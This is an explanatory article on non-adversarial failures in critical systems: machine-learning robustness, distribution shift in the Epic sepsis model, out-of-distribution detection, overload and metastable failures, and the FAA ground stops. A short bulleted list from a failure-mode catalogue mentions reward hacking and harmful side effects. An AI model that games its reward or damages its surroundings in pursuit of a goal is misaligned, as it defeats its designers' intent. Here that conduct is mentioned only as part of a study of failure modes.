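# Failures without an attacker as a security concern: distribution shift, overload and system changes in critical functions

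## Basic terms: robustness, attackers, security and critical functions

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs, load or surroundings differ from those its designers planned for. An attacker, or adversary, is a person, group or program that deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. Unplanned conditions often arise without an attacker, such as when a machine-learning model receives data unlike anything in its training, requests arrive faster than the servers can answer them, or a technician installs a faulty update. If the system then fails, the failure is non-adversarial, meaning that no one intended it.

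Failures without an attacker can stop large public services. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the country for more than four hours. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, excessive traffic had overwhelmed older equipment in the agency's telecommunications network, and the FAA reported no evidence of a cyberattack. The only other national ground stop since September 2001 was in 2023. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that people feared a cyberattack then too, until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake.

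### Robustness to an attacker and robustness to chance

A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the change the system must withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test does not show that the classifier can handle fog or blur, let alone an attacker. The paper therefore separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause wrong behaviour, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns noise, changing light, worn sensors and distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

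*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds of test for an ordinary neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and dogs. The network classified 94.78% of clean photographs correctly, and 73.46% of photographs with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. When an attack program altered the clean photographs, moving no colour value by more than 8 steps on a 255-step scale, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

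The corrupted pictures look worse to a person than the attacked ones, whose changes are close to invisible. The scores differ because of how the damage is chosen. For corruptions, Croce and colleagues average the accuracy over types and severities, because nobody is aiming at the classifier's decision. For attacks, they use a stricter count, in which a photograph x with correct label y earns a point only if the classifier still answers y for x + δ under every permitted change δ. The attack program searches for a δ that makes the classifier fail, with full knowledge of the model, so the zero describes accuracy against a well-informed attacker. Training against attacks helps a good deal, and the best entry on their list in 2021 kept about 67% accuracy under attacks of the same size.

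Medical images show a similar gap. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested a small classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. It scored 0.813 on clean images, 0.775 on images with noise, blur and similar defects, and 0.231 under the stronger of two attacks, which is well below guessing. Random damage tends to pull a model towards guessing, and making its answers reliably wrong usually requires someone to choose the damage. The ranking of the four designs compared also changed, with one coming third under corruptions and first under the stronger attack. These were tiny models trained on 50 images per class, so their scores are not a forecast for commercial hospital software.

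*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, so the input need not look unusual. The paper compares a stop sign that an attacker has altered with one that the wind has blown over. A self-driving car that misses the sign enters the junction in both cases. Distribution shift can also occur by chance or by design, since an attacker can cause it on purpose, as *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) points out. Preparing for chance shifts is difficult because people can rarely predict which ones will occur, a problem that *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) treats as central.

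### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, usually following *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the service it should deliver. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may later lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant for years until some input or circumstance activates it. Engineers also call a dormant fault a latent defect.

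The 2023 ground stop went through this chain of fault, error and failure twice. Contract workers deleted files (the fault), which left a gap in the stored information (the error), and the system that alerts pilots and airports to hazards went down (the failure). The air traffic service depended on those alerts, so the outage was an external fault for it and led to a second failure, with aircraft stuck at their gates. Avižienis and colleagues describe how one system's failure becomes the next system's external fault, and they define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults.

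Many errors never cause a failure. A spare component may take over, or the program may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it. Failures can take several forms. A website that answers a minute late has a timing failure. If the pneumonia classifier labels a blurred X-ray healthy, that is a content failure, and it is unsignalled if no warning comes with the answer. A system can also halt completely, which is easy to notice.

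The scheme fits machine learning imperfectly, because nobody can point to a single faulty line in a neural network. The nearest thing to a fault is a gap in what the model learned, which stays dormant until the model receives an image that exposes it. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases. When a service meets its written specification but is still unacceptable to its users, they place the fault in the specification.

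Attacks fit into the same chain. An attack is a malicious external fault, and to do harm it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. External accidents usually need one too. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion attempt to physical interference that gets in because shielding is missing. Of the 31 classes of fault they list, 25 are non-malicious, though this doesn't show how often each class occurs. Some of the 25 involve deliberate acts, as when an operator breaks a procedure without realising what may follow.

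Usage varies, so it helps to check which definitions a document follows. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) still uses the three words in the 2004 sense. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error and so nearly swaps the 2004 meanings of "fault" and "error".

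### The three aims of security

Security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who have no right to it. Integrity means that nothing alters the system or its data improperly. Availability means that people can use the system and its data when they need them.

A non-adversarial failure usually damages availability or integrity. Overload makes a service slow or unreachable. A mistaken deletion damages the data and often takes the service down afterwards. Confidentiality suffers less often, because a leak requires someone to receive the data, and in an accident nobody is looking for it. Still, one wrong setting may open private files to strangers.

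Whether accidents count as integrity failures depends on how integrity is defined. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defines it as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Under that definition, a fully authorised technician who installs a broken update has not breached integrity. Avižienis and colleagues start from a broader definition, the absence of improper alterations, and narrow "improper" to "unauthorised" only when they discuss security. In practice, the term is used more loosely than either definition allows. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify a doctored X-ray under integrity, although the attacker changes only the image, not the model. By that standard, an X-ray blurred by a faulty scanner should count too.

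Availability raises less of a problem. Even if the definition mentions only authorised users, an overloaded system fails those users whatever the cause.

Avižienis and colleagues recount that dependability researchers long studied only non-malicious faults, while security researchers concentrated on confidentiality. Both groups later found that they had covered only part of the problem.

### Critical functions

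A critical function is a service whose interruption stops an organisation from doing what it exists to do or endangers people who depend on it. A practical test is to ask what else stops when the service does. A broken payment system in a hospital canteen causes queues, but if doctors and nurses cannot see allergies, test results or drug orders, treatment becomes slower and more dangerous, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. Whether a pneumonia classifier is critical depends on how it is used. Radiologists can do without it for a day if it provides a second opinion, but probably not if it decides which scans a lone night doctor reads first.

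An air traffic service exists to keep aircraft moving and safely apart, and controllers need radar data and radio contact to do it. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that on 13 November the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, and controllers used them to land the nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. The FAA let critical military, police and emergency flights continue, but all other flights stopped. Texas Public Radio reports that airlines had cancelled about 5,000 flights by 8 p.m. Eastern time.

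The FAA chose to order the ground stop, so Avižienis and colleagues would call it a shutdown, which someone with authority orders, rather than an outage, which follows from a failure. The FAA gave up availability to protect safety, two aims that they say can conflict. The length of a stoppage is a poor measure of how much went wrong in the system, because a cautious operator may stop everything over a partial fault.

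### Intentional and unintentional failures of machine learning

By 2019 the literature on how machine learning fails had outgrown its readers. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers in two years on attacks alone, and more again on failures without an attacker. They put both into one catalogue. An intentional failure has an active adversary behind it, who wants to force a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the model. An unintentional failure is one where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Eleven attacks stand on the intentional side. The unintentional side has six entries:

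- Reward hacking: a system that learns by trial and error collects the reward its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted.
- Side effects: the system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal. A cleaning robot whose designers reward it only for moving a box will probably knock over the vase in its path.
- Distributional shifts: the system works in one environment and cannot adapt to another. Two agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.
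- Natural adversarial examples: inputs that no attacker has touched and that the model still gets wrong. Researchers find them by searching for its hardest cases.
- Common corruption: the system cannot handle tilted, zoomed, foggy or noisy images.
- Incomplete testing in realistic conditions: testers prepare for a doctored stop sign and never try one that the wind has knocked off.

Security people wanted such a list for practical reasons. According to Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019), inconsistent vocabulary had limited the usefulness of the research. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that when developers and lawyers heard of a machine-learning failure, they tended to think of familiar attacks such as data theft. Incident responders needed a standard way to classify incidents, and engineers needed a threat model, a statement of what an attacker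 can know and do, to work through before deploying a system. Policymakers wanted to know which harms existing law might already cover.

Someone responding to a misbehaving model may also not know at first which half of the list applies. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks no access rule in the traditional sense, because they only send queries or data, as any user might.

For each attack in the catalogue, Siva Kumar and colleagues note whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but for all six unintentional failures they write "Safety of the system", even where the failure leaves users with a tool they can no longer rely on. The catalogue omits overload and faulty updates, and a crashed server hardly produces a "formally correct" outcome, so the unintentional side covers only some non-adversarial failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy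 of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes the catalogue as one of the first in the industry and extends the work to AI systems that act on their own.

On the day of the ground stop, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that nothing indicated a threat to the country and that the public had no reason to be afraid, Texas Public Radio reports. That was a reasonable answer about enemies, but an attack that grounded the same aircraft for the same hours would have stranded the same passengers. Should an organisation take the loss of a function less seriously when there is no attacker, if the same function is lost for the same time?

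## Distribution shift: inputs that no longer resemble the training data

A machine-learning model can stop doing its job while its software stays exactly the same, because its error rate depends on the data it receives as well as on the program. Let x stand for an input, such as a hospital patient's temperature, pulse and blood results, and y for the correct answer, such as whether that patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference between two joint distributions:

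P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

Distribution shift is a difference between P_train, the distribution of the data the model learned from, and P_deploy, the distribution of the data it receives in use. Medical researchers often call this "dataset shift", as in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021).

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

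P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common an input is, and P(y | x) is how likely an answer is for that input. P(y) is how common an answer is, and P(x | y) describes what inputs with that answer look like. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors has changed.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then receives paintings. The paintings look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a chair is still "chair".

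In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, sepsis patients might look alike everywhere but be more common at one hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found sepsis in 7.1% of hospital visits at one US health system and 2.2% at another. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. About 38% of its alerts would be right at the higher rate, but only 15% at the lower one.

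In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, mention models that predict electricity demand from the time of day, temperature and humidity and fail as renewable energy spreads. Once many homes have solar panels, they draw less power from the grid on an equally hot afternoon.

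A change of definition can have the same effect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits against three official definitions of sepsis. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, 3,881 under a public-health definition and 2,366 under a hospital-quality definition. A hospital that switched definitions would immediately change P(y | x), even with the same patients. The model's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.89 on Sepsis-3, 0.85 on the public-health definition and 0.94 on the hospital-quality one, so a shift does not always lower the score.

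Real shifts usually combine several types. Even pure label shift changes P(y | x), because a fever is weaker evidence of sepsis where sepsis is rare. Terminology also varies. Tamang and colleagues count new classes as concept shift, which they also call semantic shift. An example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. This case is worse than the others in one respect, because the model cannot output the right answer.

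### What low training error can and cannot promise

Training usually means adjusting a model f until its average loss on n examples is small:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the examples are independent draws from P_train, the average loss over them is a good estimate of the model's error on further draws from P_train, provided there are enough examples and the model has not simply memorised them. It may not be a good estimate of the error on draws from P_deploy if P_deploy differs from P_train.

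Liu and colleagues show what it would take to account for the deployment distribution. Multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio P_deploy(x, y) / P_train(x, y) gives more weight to examples that are more common in deployment than in training, so the average becomes an estimate of the error in deployment.

Suppose 95% of the X-rays used to train a classifier come from fixed scanners, where it errs 1% of the time, and 5% come from portable scanners, where it errs 21% of the time. Its overall error rate is 2%. If half the X-rays later come from portable scanners, the overall error rate rises to 11%, even though the classifier is no worse on either kind of image.

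The ratio is undefined for inputs that never occur in training, because its denominator is zero. Two models can agree on every training example and disagree on all of those inputs, and training error gives no reason to prefer either one. Low training error is good evidence about familiar inputs, but any confidence about unseen ones has to come from an assumption that the pattern in the training data continues to hold.

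Often the model has learned the wrong pattern. Tamang and colleagues describe how models that minimise average loss tend to rely on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no lasting connection to it. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, the model can learn to treat grass as a sign of a dog and then fail to recognise a dog photographed indoors.

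### Why the failure is silent

A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to divide 100% of the probability between them. It will therefore label a fox as one or the other, quite possibly with a high probability.

The arithmetic of a simple model shows where the false confidence comes from. Logistic regression, the method behind the first version of the sepsis model discussed below, adds up the inputs with fixed weights to get a number z, then converts z into a probability:

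p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z = 2 the probability is 88%, and when z = 6 it is 99.75%. Suppose z never exceeded 2 in the training data, and a new patient has a blood result so extreme that z reaches 6. The formula gives a near-certain answer about a kind of patient for whom there is no data. The percentage depends on how far the input lies from the dividing line between the two answers, not on how closely it resembles the training data. Neural networks usually end in a similar formula and can go wrong in the same way.

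In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, this is an unsignalled content failure. The server returns wrong answers on time and logs no errors. People find out when they compare the answers with what turned out to be true. In a hospital that may take days, and in many settings nobody makes the comparison.

Skin-cancer software can become much less accurate on images unlike its training data. In *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), the best algorithm from a 2019 international challenge is reported to have had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across diagnoses) of 82.0% on images like those it had learned from, but 58.8% on images meant to reflect the variety of real clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard, and according to the review, a system may answer confidently where it would be safer to defer to a doctor.

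### An alert during an epidemic

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a condition that an alert is designed to detect. The alert has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of patients with the condition, and 90% specificity, meaning it does not flag 90% of those without it. Then an epidemic of another disease gives many patients without the condition fevers and fast pulses, and the alert's specificity falls to 75%.

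| | Before | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Other patients flagged | 90 | 225 |
| Total alerts | 170 | 305 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 26% |

The staff's workload has nearly doubled, although the software has not changed. The alert still flags the same 80 ill patients, so a report that tracked only sensitivity would show nothing wrong. But if the staff still have time for only 170 alerts and cannot tell which ones are right, they will reach about 45 of the 80, and the hospital will lose almost half the benefit of the alert.

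The 900 patients in 1,000 who aren't ill now look different, so a flagged patient is much less likely to be ill than before. This means P(y | x) has changed too. The shift isn't label shift, because 100 patients in 1,000 are ill both before and after.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The usual evidence on its performance is two 2021 studies, both with Andrew Wong as first author. They cover version 1 from 2018 to 2020, so they don't show how well the version Epic sells now performs.

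The external validation covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 of them (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (two-thirds). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of alerts were correct and that the AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

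Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, attributed that gap largely to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. So a good part of the gap is a mismatch in y, which could arise without any shift in the patient population.

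The model may also rely on a shortcut. Researchers quoted in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspect that some of its input data encodes clinicians' own suspicions about the patient. Version 1, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. A model that relies on such signs will look accurate on past records but add little for patients nobody suspects yet, who are the ones an early warning is meant to help.

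Differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists version 1's AUC at nine hospitals in a single study, ranging from 0.54, barely above guessing, to 0.72. The share of patients with sepsis also varied, from 4.0% to 12.1%, but AUC doesn't depend on that share, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Under pure label shift, AUC would have been the same at every hospital, so the patients, or the way hospitals recorded them, must have differed in other respects.

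The second 2021 study is the closest real counterpart to the epidemic example. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and compared alerts in the week three weeks before that date with alerts in the week three weeks after.

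| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. By then, the University of Michigan had paused the alerts after its nurses complained that there were too many.

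Wong and colleagues showed that P(x) moved sharply and that the workload grew with it. They did not measure accuracy, so whether the model's answers got worse remains unknown, although people often cite these numbers as proof that COVID-19 broke the model. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which sent home many patients who would never have triggered an alert, and that alone would raise the share of patients who did. But the total number of alerts also rose, and that increase must have come from new or sicker patients. Some of the extra alerts may well have been useful, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. However, hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

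Epic has since replaced the model, though not everywhere. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that work on version 2 began in February 2021, some months before the critical validation was published, and that Epic switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2 appeared in the second half of 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, unlike the first version, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients.

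In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the figures for version 1. Staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case beginning within the next 12 hours.

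The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. The good results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

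By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

### How newer models hold up

Version 2 improved partly because it was trained on each hospital's own patients, which moved P_train closer to P_deploy. How much this helped is unclear, because Wong and colleagues had no site that used the model without local training. Their data also came from the period immediately after each hospital switched over, when a shift has had little time to develop. Dutta and colleagues used a copy of version 2 trained on patients seen in early 2023 and found no drift in its performance between March and August 2024. This is limited evidence, because an ordinary spring and summer is a mild test compared with the spring of 2020.

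Epic's older models have a weaker record. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, with 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the research in the review had tested first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but the result still applies to the organisations running version 1.

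In a 2026 study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites, Epic's separate sepsis model for children identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. It did worse for Black children and in smaller community hospitals. A children's hospital in Ohio had developed the model, so the change of setting may have contributed to the poor results. Epic objected that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's own. As with the adult model in 2021, the study doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from a change in patients and how much from a change in definition.

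The same tendency appears in radiology across many more models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites an earlier systematic review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside the place where they were developed. For nearly a quarter, the AUC fell by 0.1 or more. The review attributes these declines to differences in scanners, imaging procedures and patients. Training a model to resist attacks does not necessarily prepare it for such ordinary changes of setting.

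Large language models are harder to assess, because outsiders seldom know what text the models were trained on and so can't easily tell which requests fall outside it. Liu and colleagues note that language models, and models that also handle images, still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift despite much work on making them behave as intended. The cat-and-dog problem also applies to them. A language model picks each word from probabilities that always add up to 1, so it produces a fluent answer whatever the question. It will answer "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely.

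### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to help people notice failures that would otherwise be silent, by flagging inputs unlike those the model learned from. The system calculates a score for how unusual the input is alongside the model's answer. If the score is too high, the system withholds the answer and passes the case to a fallback, usually a person.

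One common rule uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average training input, allowing for how much the training inputs normally vary:

D²(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Here φ(x) is a list of measurements taken from the input, μ is the average of that list over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. To use the rule, a developer goes through four steps:

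1. Choose the measurements φ. For images these are usually hundreds of numbers from inside the neural network.
2. Calculate μ and Σ from the training data.
3. Calculate D² for ordinary inputs that played no part in training, and set a threshold τ that only a small share of them exceed, say 5%.
4. For each new input, let the model answer if D² is at most τ, and abstain otherwise.

Take an X-ray classifier with only two measurements, brightness and sharpness. Suppose that training images have an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 10, and an average sharpness of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two vary independently, the formula reduces to

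D² = ((brightness − 120) / 10)² + ((sharpness − 50) / 5)²

and if both follow a bell curve, 5% of ordinary images score above 5.99. An image with brightness 130 and sharpness 50 scores 1, so the classifier answers. A faulty scanner produces an image with brightness 145 and sharpness 40. It scores 6.25 + 4 = 10.25, and the system sends it to a radiologist.

False alarms take a lot of staff time to check. If a service receives 100,000 ordinary inputs a day, a 5% false alarm rate produces 5,000 flags. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If another 100 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 of them, fewer than 2% of all flags mark an unfamiliar input. People who find nothing wrong in 98 cases out of 100 tend to stop looking carefully.

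Raising the threshold flags fewer inputs but lets more bad ones through. In the X-ray example, τ has to rise to 13.8 to bring false alarms down to 0.1%, or 100 a day. The image from the faulty scanner then passes as normal because its score, 10.25, is below the threshold.

Even a well-chosen threshold misses some failures. An X-ray of a disease missing from the training data may have ordinary brightness and sharpness, so a score based on those measurements can miss it. Better measurements help with such cases, but no score calculated from inputs alone can detect pure concept shift, because the inputs are the same as before and only the correct answers have changed. Detecting concept shift requires people to keep collecting correct answers and comparing them with the model's.

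The rule also flags inputs that the model would have handled well. Tamang and colleagues argue that a good system should both answer correctly for a dog in a raincoat and reject the fox. Distance from the training data alone isn't enough to separate the two cases, since the dog in the raincoat may be the more unusual picture.

Judging many inputs together is easier than judging them one at a time. If the 100,000 inputs are independent, the number of false flags will vary by only about 70 between ordinary days. A day with 6,000 flags is then strong evidence that something has changed, even though about 5,000 of them are the usual false alarms. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) tested this kind of detection in a simulation, using the retinal photographs of adequate quality from a collection of 186,266, and concluded that effective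 tools exist for finding shifts that matter to patients. It recommends testing them on real past shifts before relying on them in live use. Tamang and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the field has not yet settled on best practice for complex real-world data.

Abstaining also requires someone to be free to take the case. A hospital or company will have enough staff for the usual number of flags, but a shift affects many inputs at once and raises that number, as when a blackout left many robotaxis needing human help at the same time. If a shift raises the flag rate in the example from 5% to 20%, staff who could just manage 5,000 cases a day will receive 20,000.

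## Overload: demand that exceeds capacity and prevents recovery

A team that can check 5,000 cases a day but receives 20,000 is overloaded, because work arrives faster than the team can complete it. Computers can reach the same state within seconds, as the FAA's older network equipment did in November 2026. Users notice an overload much sooner than wrong answers from a classifier, because pages stop loading and messages stop arriving. But some overloads continue for hours after the surge or breakdown that started them has passed, and restarting the machines may only bring the failure back.

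### Why delay grows so fast near full capacity

The simplest model has one server and one queue. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive each second, and μ the average number the server can complete each second. Suppose that requests arrive independently and at random, and that the time each one takes also varies at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). As long as λ is below μ, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

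W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula follows from two equations. If the system holds L requests on average, a new arrival finds L others there, and each takes 1/μ seconds on average, so the new request is finished after W = (L + 1)/μ seconds. If λ requests arrive each second and each stays W seconds, then L = λW. Substituting the second equation into the first gives μW = λW + 1, which rearranges to the formula above.

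For a server that can complete 100 requests a second, the results are:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 9 |
| 99 | 1 s | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 s | 999 |

Increasing arrivals from 90 to 99 adds 10% more traffic but makes the delay ten times longer. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the server needs spare time to clear each bunch. Idle time from earlier can't be used for this. At 90 arrivals the server has 10% of its time to spare, but at 99 it has only 1%, so one bunch is often still waiting when the next arrives.

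Above 100 arrivals a second, the queue keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilizes. At 110 arrivals a second, 600 requests are waiting after a minute, and a new one waits six seconds. Real services have many servers and less regular traffic, so their numbers differ, but their wait times still rise steeply near full use.

### Busy servers that achieve nothing

The formula assumes that senders wait indefinitely, but most programs that send requests give up after a timeout. If the timeout is five seconds, then after a minute at 110 arrivals per second, each request reaches the front of the queue one second after its sender has given up. The server processes it anyway, unless the software checks for abandoned requests.

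This server still completes 100 requests a second, so a dashboard that counts completed requests would show it working at full speed. But its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, is zero. At 99 arrivals a second, fewer than 1% of requests take longer than five seconds, so goodput is about 98 requests a second. Increasing traffic by roughly a tenth has therefore eliminated all useful output.

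Handling failures also takes work. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), describes an outage at the music service Spotify in which servers wrote extra log entries for every request that timed out, and this extra work made further timeouts more likely.

### Metastable failure

An overload is metastable if it sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues introduced the term to distributed computing in 2021, after reviewing a decade of experience with very large systems. Their abstract, reproduced in Tanglao (2022), *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, describes outages that last minutes to hours and can occur without a hardware failure, configuration error or software bug. The cause is often a feature added to make the system faster or more reliable.

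Such a failure starts with the system in a vulnerable state, in which it can handle its load but has too little spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload. A trigger then causes an overload by raising the load or lowering the capacity. The overload sets off a feedback loop, called a sustaining effect, that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is gone.

Retries are the most common sustaining effect. Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program on the same machines then reduces its capacity to 600.

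| Stage | Capacity per second | Load per second | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1,000 | 700 | 300 to spare |
| Interference starts | 600 | 700 | 100 too many |
| Clients retry | 600 | 1,400 | 800 too many |
| Interference ends | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 too many |

At first the service is short by only 100 requests a second, but those requests stay in the queue and delay the ones behind them. If clients give up after one second, the queue takes about six seconds to grow long enough that every request times out. Each client then retries once, which doubles demand from 700 requests a second to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second, which is still 400 short of demand. An engineer investigating at that point finds healthy machines and a normal number of users.

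The outcome depends on timing. If the interference had ended while retries had raised the load to only 900, the recovered service could have cleared the backlog. Huang and colleagues describe this as a race between the engineers and the feedback loop, which the engineers lose when load passes normal capacity.

They also prove a condition under which a system will always recover. If C is its normal capacity and w is the largest factor by which feedback can worsen the ratio of load to capacity, the system is safe whenever its normal load is below

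C_stable = C / w

In the example, C is 1,000 and w is 2, so the threshold is 500 and a service running at 700 is vulnerable. If each client may retry twice, w is 3 and the threshold falls to 333. If clients may retry without limit, the threshold falls to zero and any load is unsafe.

Few operators can afford to stay below such a threshold, since it means leaving half or two-thirds of their machines idle. The gain from exceeding it can be large, as with a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers so that most requests never reach the database. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support a service receiving 3,000. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can carry and its answers time out. The cache refills only from successful answers, so it stays empty.

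Reducing a system's everyday error rate can make its next big failure worse. Brooker (2021) points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, because most errors are brief and a second attempt succeeds. But retries also make a small outage more likely to become a storm of retries.

### How common metastable failures are

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, a mechanism that multiplied work, and typical remedies such as turning requests away. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked, for a total of 22 cases at 11 organisations. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in the preceding decade.

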